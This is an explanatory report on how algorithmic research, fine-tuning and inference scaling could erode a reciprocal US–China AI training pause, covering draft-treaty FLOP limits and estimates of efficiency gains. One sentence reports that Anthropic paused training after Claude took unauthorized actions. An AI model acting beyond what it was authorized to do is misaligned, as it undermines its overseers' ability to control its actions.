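# Algorithmic research, fine-tuning and inference scaling during a reciprocal AI training pause

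## What a training pause limits and what it leaves open

In a reciprocal AI pause, each of several rivals halts specified AI development only as long as the others do. The rivals could be companies, though the more detailed proposals center on the United States and China. The pause would usually cover training new models on very large numbers of specialized chips. AI systems also improve in other ways. Researchers find better methods through small experiments, and developers train existing models further or train one model on the outputs of another. Anyone running a finished model can often get better answers by letting it work for longer. If the terms don't make clear whether such work is allowed, each side has to decide for itself whether a rival that continues it is violating the pause.

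### How developers make and use a model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Developers set them by training the model rather than writing them by hand.

Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest part of the work. Software feeds the model passages from a very large dataset, and at each point the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned general patterns, including grammar, facts, computer code and a good deal of reasoning.

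Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5.6 × 10^12), or roughly 10^24 FLOP.

Post-training covers any training after pre-training that changes the parameters. After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

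The model's parameters stay fixed during deployment. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. It takes about two FLOP per parameter to produce each token, so the 30-billion-parameter model above needs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The total grows with the number of tokens, and "reasoning" models generate a large number of them before they give an answer.

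Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) to train but may then run on a cluster of only a few.

### Why proposals fix on large training runs

That gap in hardware is a large part of why pause proposals aim at training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Their case for verification rests on the chips: these are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them.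 A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centers, so inspectors would know where to start looking. (Barnett, who makes these last two points, is also a co-author of the draft treaty, so the two works are not independent voices.)

Stopping the training run for a dangerous model is much easier than containing the model once it exists, because a government would then have to control every machine able to run it. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, small enough for a single cheap drive, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

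FLOP are a convenient unit for such a limit because the total does not depend on how a developer arranges the work. A thousand chips running for one month can perform the same number of operations as a hundred identical chips running for ten months. A developer can calculate the total before a run begins. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the maximum afterwards. Nvidia's H100 chip, which is commonly used as a reference, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP over ninety days would need about 26,000 H100s, which are hard to hide.

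The unit's weakness is that it measures the inputs to training, while the concern is about the capabilities of the resulting model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so they set their ceiling low.

### Why scope matters more when a pause is reciprocal

A company or state that pauses alone can decide for itself what the pause covers, since no rival has promised anything in return, but it gains little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues similarly in its essay *When AI builds itself* that a single laboratory could stop immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads.

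A reciprocal pause needs to define which work is prohibited and which is still allowed. Suppose both sides have stopped their large training runs, and six months later one releases a model that is markedly better at programming. The other side cannot tell from test scores alone whether the improvement came from a secret training run, a few weeks of reinforcement learning on the old model, or letting the old model spend ten times as long on each problem. If the terms are clear only about the secret run, the worried side will interpret the rest for itself, and it may restart training in response to work its rival honestly thought was allowed. Very strict terms create a different problem, because they make ordinary commercial work a breach.

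The gray zone covers activity that raises AI capability but that the terms of a pause neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid. Defection is conduct by one side that entitles the other to treat the reciprocal condition as broken. The practical question is how much gray-zone activity, and what kind, should count as defection.

Participants in a pause would have reason to suspect one another. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others stop could take the lead, and it considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

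### Compute, algorithms and data

A limit on FLOP restricts compute, one of three things that determine what a model can do. The other two are data and algorithms, meaning the model's design and training procedure. Their effects roughly multiply, so a method that makes every operation twice as useful improves a model about as much as doubling the hardware.

Researchers express the benefit of an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. If a developer's usual recipe needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach 70 percent on some test, and a revised recipe needs only 10^23, the revision has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. If cleaner data brings a further gain of 2, and the two improvements do not overlap, the combined gain is 6, and a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one that would previously have needed 6 × 10^24. In practice improvements do overlap,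 and a gain measured on one test or at one scale may be larger or smaller at another, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Algorithmic improvements can still be large enough to undermine a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If someone found another improvement of that size during a pause, a training run at a legal limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP using the old methods. That is more computation than was used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two 2025 models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier at the time.

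Four kinds of activity can raise capability while the count for new large runs stays at zero:

- Small-scale algorithmic research uses many cheap experiments to find methods that get more out of each operation.
- Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning change the parameters of a model that already exists, typically with far less computation than its pre-training took.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and so passes on abilities that the teacher's developer paid for.
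- Inference scaling spends more computation each time someone uses a model, for instance on longer reasoning or on many parallel attempts, and leaves the parameters alone.

### The limits in one draft agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Training below these limits but above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

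The largest cluster that an owner could legally keep out of inspectors' sight, sixteen H100s, performs about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s at half of peak speed. At that rate, it would reach the training limits in the following times.

| Training compute | Treatment in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this level | About 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training above this level | About 5 months |
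| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training above this level | About 4 years |

A cheat with one small cluster would therefore not come close to training a forbidden new model in any useful time. Forbidden post-training would take five months, which a government or a company could easily wait. Using several clusters together would shorten every time in the table. Ten of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months if they lost no time to communication. Barnett lists this kind of distributed training among the developments that could undo a regime based on compute thresholds.

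Among the gray-zone activities, the FLOP limits most directly restrict reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They also cover distillation to the extent that the student model's training is large. Algorithmic experiments can stay below 10^22 FLOP indefinitely, so the draft pairs its numerical limits with legal restrictions on research into more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but support them here because, they argue, a cap on computing power alone would let capability keep rising through algorithms. A pause that set only FLOP thresholds would leave that research unrestricted.

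Running existing models would remain legal, on Barnett's stated premise that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly enough to include any system that can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, and such a system could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. It also says that humans still choose most of the research directions, so Claude is some way short of a model that builds its successor. Still, a pause signed now would begin with tools already in use for AI development, and a rule permitting all inference would permit their use.

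### Where things stand in late 2026

No reciprocal pause was in force in early December 2026. The idea has moved from advocacy groups to AI companies, though so far only as a conditional offer. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. The means of verification do not yet exist, so the statement commits the company to little for now. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

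Anthropic paused some AI training unilaterally, so its rivals had no obligation to follow. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved pre-training researchers to security and safeguard work and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI risk but have not agreed to a pause. Their officials held a first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communication about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish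 AI dialogue*, 2026). Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi also asked for closer coordination on AI security risks, while Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain the technology. It is unclear whether the separate November round of the dialogue took place.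 Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should take up next, still carried a caption describing the round as set for November. There appears to be no public account of a session or any results.

Competition over computing power continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

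## Small-scale algorithmic research

A limit on training compute affects algorithmic research less than any other gray-zone activity, because the experiments can stay far below the draft treaty's thresholds. How much this research undermines a pause depends on whether the resulting methods also improve large models, and on how quickly they reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

### From an idea to a large run

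An improvement usually begins as a change to one part of the training recipe, such as the rule that updates the parameters or the filter that selects web pages for the dataset. A researcher trains two small models that differ only in that part and compares them. One H100 running at half its peak speed completes a run of 10^19 FLOP in under six hours, so one person can test several ideas a week.

A difference found in one small comparison may be due to chance or may vanish in a bigger model. The researcher therefore repeats the comparison at a series of sizes, each several times larger than the last, and plots performance against compute for both recipes. Parallel curves suggest that a large run would benefit by about the same factor. If the curves converge, the gain will probably shrink as models grow, and if they diverge, it will probably increase.

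Many promising ideas fail at this stage. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Methods that pass go into a full-size run along with other changes, and the developer learns only then whether the combination works.

The draft's numerical limits block this last step and require approval only for the larger tests before it. Unless separate rules forbid the research itself, a state could keep collecting methods throughout the pause. It could use them immediately in models at the legal limit, and in much larger models as soon as large runs resume.

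### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing power algorithmic research has needed in the past. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These include changes to model design, data handling and training procedure, and techniques for spreading a training run over many chips.

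For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. The total includes ablations, which are runs that remove one component to see how much it contributes. Barnett recorded the speed of the hardware separately, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. For example, a more efficient way of doing the same mathematics doesn't need a full training run to show that it works, though researchers may need a large cluster to test it.

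The table gives five examples. Its last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need to do the same computation at half their peak speed.

| Innovation | What it improves | Total FLOP | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | How software splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 19 minutes |
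| Transformer | The model's basic design | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm | Stability of the numbers inside the model | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Memory use when the model relates tokens to one another | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 22 hours |
| ZeRO | Dividing a training run among many chips | Negligible | 51 | Needs more chips |

Barnett also found that a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, as would a hardware cap of 8 H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to do so in rival states.

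Both of these caps are stricter than the draft treaty's limits. GPT-2's training compute was around 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the draft requires approval, and 8 H100s are half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. Barnett's operations cap also applies to the total across a paper's experiments, whereas the draft counts each run separately. The draft's limits would therefore have allowed at least as many of the innovations, and probably more.

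Several gaps in the study make research appear to need less compute than it did. Papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett counts only the first paper on each method, but a later team may have used far more compute to confirm that the method works in large models. The study also omits all post-training methods and the unpublished innovations of closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which work at the largest scales. On the other hand, the researchers in the sample had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and let their chips run for longer, which would make more innovations possible.

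Developing algorithmic innovations also takes more compute each year. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware 2.1-fold. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. A cap that would have stopped little of the research behind Llama 3 could therefore stop considerably more future research.

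### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual innovations contribute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and their results are less favorable to small-scale research. They tried to break down, by innovation, an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

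Their first experiments were ablations on a small transformer. They swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) or the method for encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as their pre-transformer baseline, because the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token) brought the total to about 76. The figure they were trying to explain was almost 300 times larger.

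They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains changed with scale. The baseline was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a stricter level, which takes larger models, it needed 29 times as much. The gains from improvements that researchers made to the transformer after 2017 barely changed with scale.

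Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls with training compute C as a·C^(−α) under the old design and as b·C^(−β) under the new one, where β is greater than α. Setting the two errors equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1−α/β), so it grows with compute. If the exponent 1−α/β were 0.3, for example, the gain would double each time compute grew tenfold. An improvement that doesn't change the exponent (α = β) gives the same gain at every scale.

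Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed about 2.6. Measured in logarithms, so that the multiplied factors add up, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the period might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

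These results suggest that much of what earlier studies recorded as algorithmic progress came from applying one or two inventions at increasingly large scale. A pause would end that growth in scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute could also prevent discoveries, since a method that will be valuable in a large run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in tests on small models of two sizes. Improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those that depend on scale made the smaller models worse than the baseline, but the gap closed as the models grew.

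The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. The estimates for large models therefore extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and slightly different curves would give very different multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality and covered innovations only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to frontier models.

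Even if they are right, "small" in their study means much smaller than the limits in the draft treaty. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times larger than the 2023 models to which they extrapolate, so it would get the full advantage of the transformer. Small experiments can also reveal a gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with runs that a single H100 could finish in under an hour, though they had the benefit of hindsight. The Chinchilla correction would have been harder to find this way, because the two ways of dividing compute perform almost equally well in small runs and differ noticeably only in large ones.

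### How fast the compute requirement falls

Studies of individual innovations don't show how quickly the overall requirement falls, so other researchers have estimated the rate from the history of released models. Their central estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold.

Discussions of the pace of algorithmic progress usually start from the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the result as a roughly two- to sixfold improvement a year. Ho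 now acknowledges that the method has a serious flaw, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and a broader measure of ability. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability equals k·ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute and b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k at about 0.168 from families of Llama models that shared one recipe but differed in size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on which model family is used to estimate k, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year.

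The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by Scher (2025), lead author of the draft treaty. Scher looked at a series of capability levels on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher plotted the successive models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line. The median slope was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by Scher's confidence in each level was about 60. Slopes for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year and were often based on only a few models.

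A commenter on the analysis objected that the results were too sensitive to individual models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. The commenter still doubted the method but forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. Scher's overall estimate, which took other research into account, was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

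Two differences explain much of the gap between 3 and 60. The lower figure covers only pre-training, whereas Scher's includes the benefits of post-training and distillation. Scher also counts only the compute for a model's own pre-training. If a small model learns from a large model's outputs, the compute used to train the large model isn't counted, so the small one looks extremely efficient. Reasoning models add to this effect because they score higher by using more compute each time they run, which isn't counted either. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

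The studies also measure different kinds of progress. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress means gaining abilities that no model yet has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the two differ greatly. Most of the advance at the frontier came from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithms shared across the industry made models only 7.5 times as efficient. Yet the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. If that pattern continued, a compute cap would do more to delay new capabilities than to stop the compute needed for existing ones from falling.

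Better data may account for a large part of the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of publicly available recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The newest dataset improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest recipe 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, far below the usual estimate. Patel and Han suggest this is because their runs were too small to show gains that need scale, their test used fairly easy questions, and they left out synthetic data and new material from human experts. They also warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that there is a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed stock of web text.

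A skeptical essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), reaches a similar view of core learning methods. Its author, who has no experience of training language models, guesses that these methods have improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018 apart from the transformer, or roughly 30 percent a year. As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small open project that trains a model to match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. It divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning methods and 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips. The split is a guess, but it shows how training costs can fall dramatically while core learning methods improve slowly.

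In Epoch AI's essay, Ho estimates the rate at around 10x a year with post-training included, and gives an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2x and 50x. Ho finds this figure puzzling because it implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that depend on scale probably both help to explain it, but Ho is not convinced that they account for the whole gain. For planning a pause, 10x a year is a reasonable middle value, and 3x and 60x are useful as slow and fast cases.

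### When a capability falls below a treaty limit

If training a capability now takes C FLOP and that requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches a limit L after log(C/L) / log(r) years. If r is 3, the requirement for a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today falls to the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after log(10)/log(3) = 2.1 years. The draft begins to require approval at 10^22 FLOP, which is 1,000 times less than the capability needs today and takes three times as long to reach.

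| Estimate | Fall per year | What the rate covers | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public recipes and datasets, small runs | 5.1 years | 15 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | Benchmark scores, without models known to be distilled | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
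| Epoch AI | 10 times | Best guess for all training | 1 year | 3 years |
| Scher, median | 16 times | Catch-up, including distillation | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | Catch-up, including distillation | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Matching the most capable models within the limits would take longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would come under the 10^24 ceiling after 4.2 years. This would take 2 years at a factor of 10 and a little over 13 months at a factor of 60.

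A state prepared to cheat wouldn't have to wait for the requirement to fall to 10^22 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at half of peak speed performs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. That is enough to reach the 10^25 capability once the requirement has fallen 40-fold, which takes 3.4 years at the slow rate, 1.6 years at the middle rate and 11 months at the fast rate. The training run would then take another year.

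Negotiators could lower the thresholds on a schedule, but each reduction would cover smaller clusters and more ordinary work. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer chip might be able to train a dangerous model, and Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, expects limits on compute would then become unworkable. He therefore thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A short pause could manage without these restrictions if algorithmic progress were 3 times a year, but at 60 times a year the main ceiling would already be failing within the first year.

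### Whether research would keep its pace

All of these rates come from years when spending, staff and computing power were growing quickly, and a pause would remove some of what drove them. Distillation would offer less once small models had learned what they could from existing large ones, because nobody could legally train a larger teacher. Gains that depend on scale would stop growing once training runs stopped getting larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute, so progress eventually stops if compute is fixed.

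The number of people working on the problem would also fall if the pause made the research illegal. Scher guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that total effort on frontier AI research would drop to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level under the draft treaty, as companies and most individuals obeyed the law and investors withdrew. Scher calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The estimate wouldn't apply to a pause that limited FLOP but left research legal. Laboratories might well then move staff from large training runs to efficiency research, and progress on small models could speed up.

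Progress need not fall as far as effort. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long agreements to restrain AI can last, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so the pace grows with the square root of compute. If the same relation held for all research effort, and for cuts as well as increases, cutting effort to 10 percent would leave 32 percent of the earlier pace, and cutting it to 1 percent would leave 10 percent. At an original rate of 10 times a year, the 10^25 capability would then reach the 10^24 ceiling after 3.2 or 10 years, instead of 1. If the pace fell in proportion to effort, it would take 10 or 100 years.

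A worldwide average is a poor guide to a rival that deliberately breaks the agreement. A government could keep a few hundred of its best researchers at work while everyone else complied. Its program would no longer benefit from ideas developed abroad, but it would keep its own staff and chips. Its progress would depend largely on whether researchers can make up for missing compute.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for research compute and human labor, and two versions of their model gave opposite results. In the basic version, the two inputs were strong substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing larger over time, the elasticity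 was near zero, which means additional labor would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

The second version fits the accounts of researchers who have seen ideas fail in large runs, as well as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. If it is right, a pause that held compute constant would gradually slow algorithmic progress, even without a ban on the research itself. But the model describes research that aims at ever larger runs. Under a pause, a cheating state would want methods that work well on a small cluster, and it could test those at full size on the chips it had. Barnett's 2025 study and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* both suggest that a lasting shortage of compute might push research toward such methods, as it already does to some extent in universities.

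Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. The answer will matter more as AI systems take over the research, because a laboratory could then add labor by running more copies of a model.

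## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of existing models

A pause on large training runs leaves existing models in place, and anyone who has a model's parameters can continue training it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap this post-training at 10^23 FLOP per run, a tenth of its limit for new models. How well the cap works depends on how much a run of that size can improve an existing model and how many such runs a developer is allowed to do.

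### Learning from examples and from scores

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or another model. This usually takes a modest amount of compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens of worked solutions. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

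Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, while fine-tuning needs someone or something that can already produce good ones. In the form of reinforcement learning that made chatbots helpful and polite, the scores reflect human preferences. A newer form uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by comparing a math answer with the known one or running code against its tests. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as a mixture of these methods over many rounds.

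### One step of reinforcement learning

In the standard setup that Khatri and colleagues used, each training step starts with 48 math problems. One group of chips runs the model and generates 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. This gives 768 rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens each. A program then compares each final answer with the correct one and awards +1 for a match or −1 otherwise.

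The software subtracts the average score for all attempts at a problem from each attempt's score, because learning depends on how the attempts compare with one another. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt has a value of 1.5 and each wrong one a value of −0.5. A second group of chips then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It sends the new parameters to the first group, which generates more attempts with them. A long run repeats this thousands of times.

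If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore works on problems that the model already solves some of the time. If the model never succeeds at a kind of task, the developer first has to find easier versions or fine-tune the model on examples.

### Which operations to count

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight FLOP per parameter for every token of a rollout, two to generate it and six to learn from it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a step with 768 rollouts of 14,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. A run of 10^23 FLOP allows about 145,000 such steps, or fewer than 12,000 if the model has 100 billion parameters.

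Generating rollouts takes a much larger share of the hardware than updating the parameters. Khatri and colleagues assigned 64 of the 80 GPUs in a typical run to generation and 16 to updates. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory while their arithmetic units are idle. An update processes whole rollouts at once, which uses the chips more fully.

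Generation's share of FLOP also rises when developers discard rollouts, as Khatri and colleagues did with problems on which every attempt had the same score. If training uses only a quarter of the generated tokens, developers generate four tokens for each one the model learns from. Generating those four takes eight FLOP per parameter, compared with six for learning from the one that is kept. Generation then makes up 57 percent of the total, which a count that excluded rollouts would miss.

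The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention rollouts. A developer could argue that generating them is ordinary inference, especially if a separate cluster did it weeks earlier. Scoring the rollouts raises the same problem when another model acts as the judge. *Thomson* (2026), a project on continual learning, used 32 extra GPUs to run the judge throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and counted them under the European Union's guidelines. Its totals were 1.63 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 4.60 × 10^23 for the larger one. A similar project could fall within or exceed a limit of 10^23 FLOP depending on whether the judge's compute counts and whether several stages are treated as one run.

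### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to learn whether the early part of a run predicts its outcome. They trained mainly on math problems and regularly tested the model on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The share that it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

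An illustrative model starts at 40 percent and has a ceiling of 70 percent, with B equal to 1 and Cmid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 55 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 62.5 percent after 30,000 and 67 percent after 90,000. Another tripling, to 270,000, would add less than two points. A rival that had already done a lot of reinforcement learning on one set of tasks would therefore gain little by continuing on the same tasks.

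The S-curve predicted the largest run well. Using only the first 50,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the model leveled off near 65 percent by 100,000 GPU-hours. The power law that researchers normally fit to pre-training would have predicted a ceiling of 100 percent. The S-curve may be less reliable in other settings, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) found that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

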